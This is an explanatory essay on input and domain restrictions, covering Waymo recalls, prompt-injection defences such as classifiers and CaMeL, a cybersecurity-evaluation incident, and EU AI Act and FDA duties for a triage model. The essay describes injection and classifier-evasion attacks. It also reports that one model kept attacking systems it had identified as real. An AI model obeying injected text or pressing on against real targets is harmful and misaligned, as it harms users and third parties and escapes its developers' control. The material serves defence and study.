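On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the same city on 4 April.

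The car had inferred that a condition of safe driving might no longer hold, but its response was one suited to a puddle. At 40 miles per hour, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 40 metres, so it could have stopped in time if it detected the flooding early enough. Waymo reported neither the detection distance nor a cause. It described the defect as one of response, saying that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane.

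Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software and estimated that every one had the defect. On the day of the accident, it applied an interim remedy that narrowed the cars' "approved scope of operation". Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on fast roads, but did not change how a car reacts to water. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

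In the terms of the sample domain, Waymo had added a restriction based on outside data because the car could not yet be trusted to act on what it inferred. A company that owns its whole fleet can enforce such a restriction well because it can keep its cars parked. But the restriction depends on the risk of flooding rather than the presence of water, so a car may still encounter a flood when the data doesn't indicate a risk.

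On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and a journalist's Waymo got stuck three times, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Waymo said that its flood measures were in place but that the streets flooded before any official flash flood advisory. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) likewise reports that one car encountered floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued an alert. The late alert can't be the whole explanation, because Waymo told the Journal-Constitution that these alerts are only one of its inputs, and AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the company also follows forecasts and live weather conditions.

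The Atlanta cars may not have had the same fault as the one in San Antonio, since the recall concerned higher-speed roads and at least one of the stalled cars was on North Avenue, a city street. Still, the case shows that a restriction based on forecasts does not cover floods that come without warning. Safety then depends on the car's own detection and response, and Waymo had not finished repairing the response.

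Waymo then paused its service in six southern cities during further storms, in some cases only briefly. On 18 November it also suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes several cars that could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Getting stuck is better than driving into a creek, but a stationary car can block an ambulance. Pausing the service before the streets flood avoids both problems.

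### Closed lanes and the November recalls

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April, the same month as the flood, in which the company's cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first cause is a failure of detection, and the second is a failure of response like the one in the flood, except that here the software was weighing one danger against another.

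This time Waymo changed the software so that it recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned roadworks and made more remote assistance available. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all 3,871 affected vehicles had the update by 29 June.

The incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV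 bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway trips in other states too. On 19 November it filed a recall covering its fleet of 4,488 vehicles, with the final remedy still to come.

The interim measure again narrows the domain, but it is much easier to check than the one for floods, because every freeway is on the map and nobody can list the streets that will flood tomorrow. Waymo has replaced a condition its cars must infer, that the lane is open, with one they can look up, that the road is not a freeway. The new restriction is reliable because it is broad, but it also rules out all the freeway trips on which every lane would have been open.

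Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that also responded correctly at first, stopping for a school bus, but then drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

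| Case | Detection | Response | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| school buses, 2025 | bus recognised | stopped, then drove on too early | new software |
| flooded road, April 2026 | water recognised | slowed and drove in | limits based on weather and maps |
| freeway roadworks, April and May 2026 | sometimes missed | sometimes put other hazards first | new software |
| officer at a junction, recalled November 2026 | officer recognised, then hidden | did not stay stopped | new software by 6 November |
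| closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | cause not established | entered and kept driving | no freeway trips |

New software has not always ended the problem. NHTSA is investigating whether the school bus update worked, because most of the violations it is looking at happened after Waymo said the update was in place. The closed-lane incidents after June raise the same doubt about the roadworks update.

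To judge how well the software recognises the edge of its domain, a regulator would need to know how many closed lanes the cars encountered and how many of those they entered. Waymo said in May that it provided over half a million trips a week. At that rate it would have made nearly three million trips between 1 October and 9 November, with eleven reported entries into closed freeway lanes. These counts alone don't show how reliable the cars are, because most trips never come near a closed lane.

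## Can what a language model reads be restricted?

Almost any text is valid input to a language model. Sassaman and colleagues protect a database with a recogniser that accepts only the few kinds of query an application needs, but a prompt in ordinary English has no such grammar to check it against. A gate can limit the prompt's length and the characters it contains, but it can't distinguish a burglar's question about a lock from a locksmith's, because both may use the same words. People want to restrict prompts by their meaning or their writer's intent, and the gate receives only the characters.

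A model with tools also reads text that its user didn't write, such as emails from strangers if it manages an inbox or web pages if it books travel. In a prompt injection, somebody places text in such material so that the model treats it as an instruction, for example to forward every email to an outside address. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the weakness to software joining the user's request and the stranger's text into one stream of tokens (word fragments). He named the attack after SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by sending the query and the user's values to the database separately. But nobody knows a reliable way to make a language model follow instructions in one part of its text and ignore them in another.

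### Sender, provenance and meaning

Engineers can restrict who sends the text, where it comes from (its provenance) or what it means. A gate can decide something exactly in each case, but often not the thing that matters most:

| Restriction | Example | What a gate can decide exactly | What it can only estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | only vetted customers may use the model | whether the request carries a valid key for a vetted account | whether the right person is using the key, and for what purpose |
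| Provenance | only the user's own words may start a payment | which channel delivered the text | who composed the words |
| Meaning | no requests for help with weapons | whether the text contains a listed phrase | whether it asks for the same help in other words |

A sender restriction uses passwords or signing keys to limit who can send requests to a model. A developer can use it to reserve a risky capability for customers it has vetted. This keeps out people without an account, but a vetted customer may lose a password or start using the model for something else. The restriction also fails once a developer releases a model's weights openly, since people who run their own copy need no account. It covers only the request, so if a vetted lawyer asks for a summary of a contract, the other side's lawyer may have written most of what the model reads.

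A provenance restriction can also cover the contract, because the program that fetches it can label it with the channel it came through, and no wording in the contract can change that label. But the label doesn't identify the author. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar that belongs to the user but isn't a trusted source, because it accepts invitations from outsiders.

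The label also has no effect unless something acts on it. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes defences that mark untrusted text inside the prompt, or repeat the user's request around it, so that the model can tell instructions from data. Even if the mark is accurate, the model may still obey the marked text. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, including one based on such marks.

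Developers use filters to restrict inputs by their meaning. A filter can check exactly whether a text contains a phrase from a forbidden list, but an attacker can rephrase the request. Developers therefore train classifiers to estimate whether a text is harmful, but these miss some harmful texts and flag some harmless ones.

### Models that no fast filter can protect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models admit no efficient prompt filter. In their setting, the filter receives each prompt before the model does, and either rejects it or passes it on. While training the filter, its builders may try out prompts on the model, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights. It must also accept nearly all prompts from some innocent source, since otherwise it could simply reject everything.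 The theorem, in words, is that for every innocent source with enough variety there exist a model and a hostile source such that

- prompts from the hostile source can make the model produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish them from innocent prompts.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The author of such a puzzle can create it quickly, but everyone else needs a set amount of computing time to solve it, even with many computers working in parallel. A model with more computing time than the filter can therefore extract information from a puzzle that the filter can't. Cryptographers have proposed several kinds of time-lock puzzle since 1996, each relying on an unproven assumption that some calculation has no shortcut.

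The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues see little use for such a filter, because a developer who could build one could use it instead of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. They also prove versions of the theorem that cover much more powerful filters, but in those versions the model cooperates with the attackers, for instance by sharing a secret key with them.

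The theorem proves only that some models defeat fast filters that work from outside the model. This rules out a general method for building such a filter for every model. It doesn't show that any model in use is one of these models, or how many hostile prompts a filter would miss on an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that attacks which looked contrived have turned out to be practical before, such as the 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. One example doesn't show how often this happens. But a developer can't dismiss the theorem by pointing to a filter's good test record, because the theorem holds even if the filter's builders can query the model during training.

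A filter has more information if it reads the model's answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for this case, but only where the harm itself is hard to recognise. They give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

### How well current filters work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published measurements of its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations with Claude users, and they increased the computation required by 23.7 percent.

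*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack on that design. In a reconstruction attack, the harmful request arrives in harmless-looking pieces, and the model puts them together. The prompt filter fails because it interprets the input differently from the model, just as a gate can parse a certificate differently from the browser behind it. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless to a filter that checks the answer without the prompt. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one attack and to 32.3 percent under another.

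Anthropic therefore replaced the prompt filter with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes. A later version has two stages, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Testers tried to get detailed answers to a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

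| Filter | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that worked on every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | none in the bounty programme |

The counts are small. If the first two designs were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about a quarter of the time. The two-stage system was also tested with different questions and a different reward scheme. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found attacks that worked on every question, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

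The final system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic in a trial where it ran without blocking anything. Since that figure includes any requests that deserved a refusal, the system would wrongly refuse at most 1 in 2,000 requests. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that worked on every question. The theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't cover this system, because the system also reads the model's internal activations, which a filter in the theorem can't do.

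These are a developer's figures for its own product, in one area of harm. They support the claim that a filter can make misuse much harder while barely affecting ordinary users. They don't show that harmful prompts never reach the model, so a proof that assumed they never do would be unfounded. Anthropic's switch to exchange classifiers also suggests that checking the prompt alone was not enough. Willison considers even a 99 percent detection rate a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1 percent that gets through.

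### Separating planning from reading

Engineers can also limit what hostile text can influence, instead of trying to recognise it. In 2023 Willison proposed one such design, the Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model with access to tools never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model without tools reads it instead. Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out a gap in this design. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who can write in the notes may get it to return a different one. The assistant then carries out the steps it planned, but sends the document to the attacker.

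CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
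2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return an email address.
4. The address inherits the email's label, because it was derived from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the reminder goes out only if the user already trusts that address. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

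Engineers can enforce the restriction that the privileged model reads only what the user wrote. The quarantined model may receive any input, but it can influence only the values it returns.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the program before it runs, so it can reject an unsafe plan before any tool is called. It translates the program into a finite-state model, in which each state is a point in the program, and a model checker searches for a path that breaks a policy. If the checker finds one, the privileged model receives the path as feedback and rewrites the program. Unlike CaMeL's policies, which apply to one tool call at a time, CaMeLoT's can cover a whole run, such as a rule that every incident ticket must eventually be closed or escalated.

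It covered 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce. The other six depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. *CaMeLoT* treats data as untrusted if its origin is uncertain, so it may block safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that features inherited from Python make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where data flows. Nikolaou and colleagues find the restricted language suitable for their analysis, but some programs had to be rewritten because they used operations the checker didn't support.

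### The cost in completed tasks

Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles email, banking, travel and team messages. They used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and included no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. Both systems blocked 17 legitimate tasks, and on another 22, both allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. Stronger models would probably reduce the planning failures, but the 17 blocked tasks result from the policies. The experiment didn't test an unprotected assistant, so it doesn't show how many tasks failed because of CaMeL.

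Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from such designs at up to 30 percent on AgentDojo but consider the usual comparison unfair. A protected assistant fails a task if it breaks a policy, while nobody counts how often an unprotected one would need a person's approval to be safe. They therefore measured how many tasks each assistant finished with no approval at all, using OpenAI's o3-mini model:

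| Assistant | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| asks only when labels break a policy | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planner | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA, which also tells the planner about the policies | 59.1% |

FIDES is an earlier Microsoft system that resembles CaMeL but plans one step at a time. Its planner may look at hidden text, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. A newer system, PRUDENTIA, can also ask the user to endorse a text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 against 75.7 percent).

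No attack succeeded in these AgentDojo tests, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would spot and refuse any harmful action. Real users who see many requests may start approving them without reading. Careless endorsement is riskier than careless approval of a single action, because a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email gives it the same authority as their own request.

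The drawbacks of these defences also depend on the task. On WASP, a set of browser tasks with injected instructions, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without asking for any approvals, while between 14.6 and 61.1 percent of attacks diverted an unprotected assistant. The tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the planner never had to read what strangers had written. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses less predictable tasks. The best of the five defences it compares, a model trained to keep instructions and data apart, completed 53.4 percent of them, compared with about 80 percent of tasks on AgentDojo.

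Assistants that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These plans averaged about 40 branches and 213 lines of code, compared with about 4 branches and 52 lines for AgentDojo tasks. Even so, the protected assistants kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

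The plan prevents an attacker from adding new actions, but untrusted content can still influence which of the planned branches runs, because the choice depends on the quarantined model's description of the screen. CaMeL's policies are difficult to apply here. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a certain point on the screen may do anything. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any protection against this influence will be probabilistic, so it would share the weakness of filters.

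Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who acknowledge that their designs gain security by preventing assistants from solving arbitrary tasks.

### What the guarantee still assumes

Dongol gives computer-checked proofs for assistants that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. The proofs compare the assistant with a reference version that follows the same plan but never obeys injected instructions. The assistant counts as secure if anything an attacker can learn from it could also be learned from the reference version, given some input. For example, suppose the user wants the assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar is then harmless by this definition, because a genuine meeting request would reveal the same information. The assistant would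 be insecure if it obeyed an injected instruction to include a password reset code, since no meeting request would make the reference version reveal one.

One theorem shows that any plan is secure in this sense if, when the assistant first reads untrusted text, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that when the model obeys doesn't depend on any secret, and that the attacker can't observe the timing of messages. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough, because the model might obey the injected text before then. With this monitor, the assistant can't reply to an email after reading it if an injection could call the reply tool. The comparison doesn't count this loss, because the reference version loses the tool too.

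The proofs also rest on seven assumptions about the software and its surroundings:

| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| trusted execution | a trusted program carries out the plan | the model can skip or change a step |
| complete mediation | every tool call goes through the monitor | the assistant has a browser outside the monitor's control |
| mediated reads | untrusted text arrives only after the monitor has allowed it | the text arrives before the monitor withdraws the tools |
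| silent denials | the attacker sees no effect of a refused call | an error message reaches the attacker |
| limited observation | the attacker sees nothing of the internal steps | displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
| fresh sessions | a new session erases all earlier untrusted text | a memory feature carries text over |
| trusted channels | attackers can't write to trusted sources | the calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

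Engineers can satisfy some of these conditions in software. Dongol notes that a program that checks every tool call before executing it, as AgentDojo's does, establishes complete mediation and mediated reads. Trusted channels depend on who can write to the user's calendar, files and contacts, and that may change after an update or a new sharing setting.

The designs also assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. They offer no protection if an attacker has tampered with a tool's description or if the planner misunderstands the request. The designs replace the assumption that no stranger's text contains an instruction, which nobody could check, with new assumptions, most of which engineers can inspect.

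### A closed environment that nobody checked

Developers can also restrict what a model reads by running it in a closed environment that contains only files, pages and messages they have prepared. This works only if the environment is actually closed, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where it was not.

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills on fictional companies in simulated networks, some of which are supplied by an outside partner, Irregular. In some tests, a misconfiguration left the machines connected to the internet, although Anthropic believed that the model was in a simulation without internet access and the prompt included this claim. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until July 2026, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident involving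 its own models. Models had gained access to real systems at three organisations in six of the runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the released versions, because the tests are meant to measure what a model can do without them. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is contained. The unchecked assumption that it was contained therefore justified both the task and the absence of other safeguards.

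The sentence in the prompt couldn't block internet access, and it made the real systems look like part of the exercise. Signs that the systems were real appeared during the runs, but they didn't reliably convince the models. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the systems as real in its written reasoning and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from these three cases because they were not a controlled comparison.

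Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents, including validating every path to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts and network records more thoroughly. A firewall can enforce a ban on internet access and a network monitor can watch for violations, but neither can do this for a restriction on the meaning of a prompt. Even trying to reach an outside address from each machine could have revealed the open connection, although a failed attempt would have ruled out only the route tested.

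## Who must make sure that an unchecked restriction holds?

If a system neither enforces nor monitors an input restriction, a person or an organisation has to make sure that it holds. Suppose a company sells hospitals a triage model that reads an emergency patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, and rates the case from 1 (immediate) to 5 (can wait). The company trained and tested the model only on adults. A pulse of 70 is normal for an adult but worryingly slow for a newborn, so the model might give a very sick baby a 5. The model doesn't receive the patient's age, so it can't detect the mistake. Somebody has to keep children's records away from it, and the documents that come with the model help determine who is responsible for that.

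### An assumption in a safety case

The company could set out its reasons for calling the model safe in a safety case. Engineers often draw such arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. A goal is a claim, a solution refers to a piece of evidence, and a context fixes the meaning or scope of a claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Authors draw it as an oval marked "A" beside the claim or reasoning step that depends on it. A fragment for the triage model might contain these elements:

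| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The model rates emergency patients safely |
| Context C1, beside G1 | "Safely" means that at most 1 patient in 100 gets a less urgent rating than senior nurses would give |
| Assumption A1, beside G1 | Every patient the model rates is at least 18 years old |
| Goal G2, supporting G1 | The model stayed within this limit on past patients like those it will rate |
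| Solution Sn1, supporting G2 | Test report on 20,000 adult patients |

A1 applies to the whole argument below G1, so it is not repeated at G2. If a hospital uses the model on children, the test report is still correct, but it no longer supports G1.

GSN allows evidence to support a goal but not an assumption, so a reviewer who wants evidence for A1 must ask the company to turn A1 into a goal. The standard leaves the reader to judge how much evidence is enough and recommends that reviewers look for counter-arguments. For A1, a reviewer would probably ask how many children come to these hospitals and what keeps their records out of the model.

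The company might respond by adding an age check to the registration software. It could then replace A1 with a goal, G3, that no record with a birth date less than 18 years ago reaches the model, and test the check to support G3. G3 excludes children only if the recorded birth dates are correct, which is a new assumption, A2. A2 can also fail, for instance if a clerk enters 1 January 1990 for an unconscious teenager without papers. But it should fail less often than A1 did, and the hospital can search its records for such placeholder dates.

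### Evidence that an assumption is failing

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to keep testing their safety case after deployment. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that they do this with safety performance indicators, measurements from the fleet that can provide evidence against the safety case throughout the product's life. UL, the organisation behind the standard, says UL 4600 prescribes the topics a safety case must cover but sets no pass mark for safety. Developers therefore have to justify their own thresholds.

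The same method would work for the triage model. Suppose its safety case allows for 1 child in every 10,000 records, and a hospital processes 50,000 records a year. The hospital would expect to find about 5 children. If it finds 12, the allowance is probably too low, because a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 12 or more only about 0.5 percent of the time. The real number may be higher still if the hospital counts only children whose birth dates somebody later corrected.

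The company also needs to know how much more dangerous the model has become. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes linking such measurements to the risk assessment behind the safety case. If the model gives one child in five too low a priority, an increase from 5 to 12 children a year would raise the expected number of such errors from 1 to 2.4 a year.

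An indicator is more useful if it changes before anyone comes to harm. Leveson, in *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program*, looks for signs that an assumption is weakening. At the hospital, one sign might be that the share of placeholder birth dates rises from 1 to 4 percent after the registration software changes. Leveson also plans actions in advance, both to keep an assumption true and to limit the damage if it fails. The hospital could train its clerks to help keep the assumption true, and have a nurse look again at every patient rated 5 to limit the damage if it fails.

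UL 4600 also determines what happens when a safety case doesn't mention a restriction. According to the scope text on GlobalSpec, developers may not presume a structured environment. If their product needs one, the safety case must specifically exclude operation anywhere else. The standard's scope includes a crowd of injured people at the exits of a building, calling driverless taxis to take them to urgent care. Developers can't ignore this situation just because they didn't design the taxi as an ambulance. By the same rule, a triage safety case that never mentioned children would have to cover them.

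### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. In the example, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the Act's Annex III lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

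A system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, including the conditions of use. The company can therefore make "adults only" part of the intended purpose by writing it in the instructions. The definition also covers sales material and technical documentation, so a brochure offering the model for "every patient" would contradict the restriction.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Under Article 9, the provider must assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse. It must first reduce these risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then address the remaining risks through safeguards and information for deployers. A busy nurse may well enter a 15-year-old's readings, and an age check is easy to build, so stating the age limit only in the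 manual would probably not be enough.

Article 13, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*, requires instructions for use that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information". The provider must include specifications for the input data "when appropriate". This leaves the provider some discretion, but omitting an age limit on which the test results depend would be hard to justify.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions. Under paragraph 4, the hospital must also ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose", but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data".

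A child's record is clearly irrelevant to a purpose that covers only adults. "Sufficiently representative" is harder to apply, because a single patient can't be representative. The phrase makes more sense for a year's worth of patients, but then it resembles the assumption that inputs follow the training distribution, which is hard to check.

The hospital controls what its own clerks enter, but perhaps not the records that an ambulance service sends straight to the model. If it doesn't control those records, paragraph 4 would not apply to them. The hospital would still have to follow the provider's instructions. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, also connects the provider's instructions under Article 13 to the deployer's duty to follow them. If the instructions exclude children, the hospital needs some way of keeping children's records out, whoever sends them.

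The hospital must also monitor the model and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the model may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the company and the authorities. Article 72 requires the company, as provider, to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on the model's performance throughout its life, including data from hospitals. A count of children's records would be useful, though the Act doesn't specifically require one.

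Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new dates:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
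| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9, 13 and 26 apply to the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | the same articles apply to AI in products under Annex I, such as certain medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply, even for older systems |

The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. A triage model that is also a medical device may fall into both groups. The amended article sets no separate date for that case, so it would be prudent for the company to prepare for the earlier of the two groups' dates. Article 72 is outside the postponed chapter, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from the postponed dates.

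These duties do not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly or it is meant for public authorities. For AI in medical devices, the Commission may also limit the provider's duties where device law already offers equal protection. It cannot use this power to limit the deployer's duties under Article 26.

### Intended use at the US Food and Drug Administration

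The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from the manufacturer's intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and test performance to one already on the market. If the triage model counts as a device, the company would state the restriction to adults in the labelling and provide evidence to support the model's performance on adults.

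US doctors are freer than European deployers to depart from that restriction. Federal law generally lets them use a legally marketed device for purposes its label doesn't mention. Under a 2021 FDA rule, a manufacturer's knowledge that doctors do this doesn't by itself give the device a new intended use. However, if the FDA considers a harmful off-label use reasonably likely, it can require a warning in the labelling when it clears the device. A warning isn't always enough, because the FDA also expects manufacturers to design against predictable user mistakes.

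The FDA's most relevant guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still a draft. It states that it is not for implementation and that even the final version will not be binding. In a February 2026 copy of the FDA's agenda, the final version is on the B-list, which is for topics the agency will finish if resources permit.

Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that the agency expects manufacturers to have a strategy for detecting and handling changes in a device's inputs or context of use that could affect its performance. Fenwick also notes that validation should test for differences between groups within the intended population. For the triage model, this would mean comparing, say, patients aged 20 with patients aged 80. It wouldn't produce evidence about children, because they are outside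 that population.

Binding rules already require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries to which a medical device may have contributed, and hospitals have their own reporting duties. But these reports come only after someone has been harmed.

If the company later wants to include children, it will probably need a new review. The FDA's final, nonbinding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can get advance approval for planned changes to a model. Such a plan might cover retraining on new adult data but is unlikely to cover a new group of patients, because the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

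### Can a written limit shift the blame?

Critics of written limits argue that a developer can exclude so many uses that almost any accident will involve an excluded one, while knowing that customers will ignore the exclusions. US accident investigators made a similar objection to Autopilot after drivers died on roads that its manual excluded. Many emergency departments register adults and children at the same desk, so the triage company can predict that staff will eventually use its model on a child.

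Suppliers reply that they can't foresee or prevent every use. A company responsible for everything its customers did would have to watch them closely or refuse to sell to them, and it could do neither if it had released the model's weights openly. A hospital that switches off the age check has also made its own decision, and it knows far more about its patients than the company does.

Which side is right depends partly on the restriction. The company can enforce an age limit with one comparison, so a sentence in the manual is a poor substitute for that check. But suppose the model also needs blood pressure readings from a cuff that fits the patient's arm. The company can't tell from a reading what size the cuff was, so it can only write the rule down, and the hospital has to train its staff to follow it.

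The AI Act partly supports both sides. If a hospital uses a chatbot sold for drafting letters to do emergency triage, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's supplier must normally help with documentation and technical access, but Article 25(2) removes this duty if the supplier has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, so in this case a written limit does shift the work to the customer.

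A written limit protects a provider much less under the Act's new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026. Even a provider that never intended such images breaks the ban if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals of the European Union regulation list usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, along with filters and training the model to refuse. But the provider's measures must demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards but need not guarantee against every misuse, which answers part of the suppliers' objection.

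| Regime | What a written limit does | What the supplier must still do |
|---|---|---|
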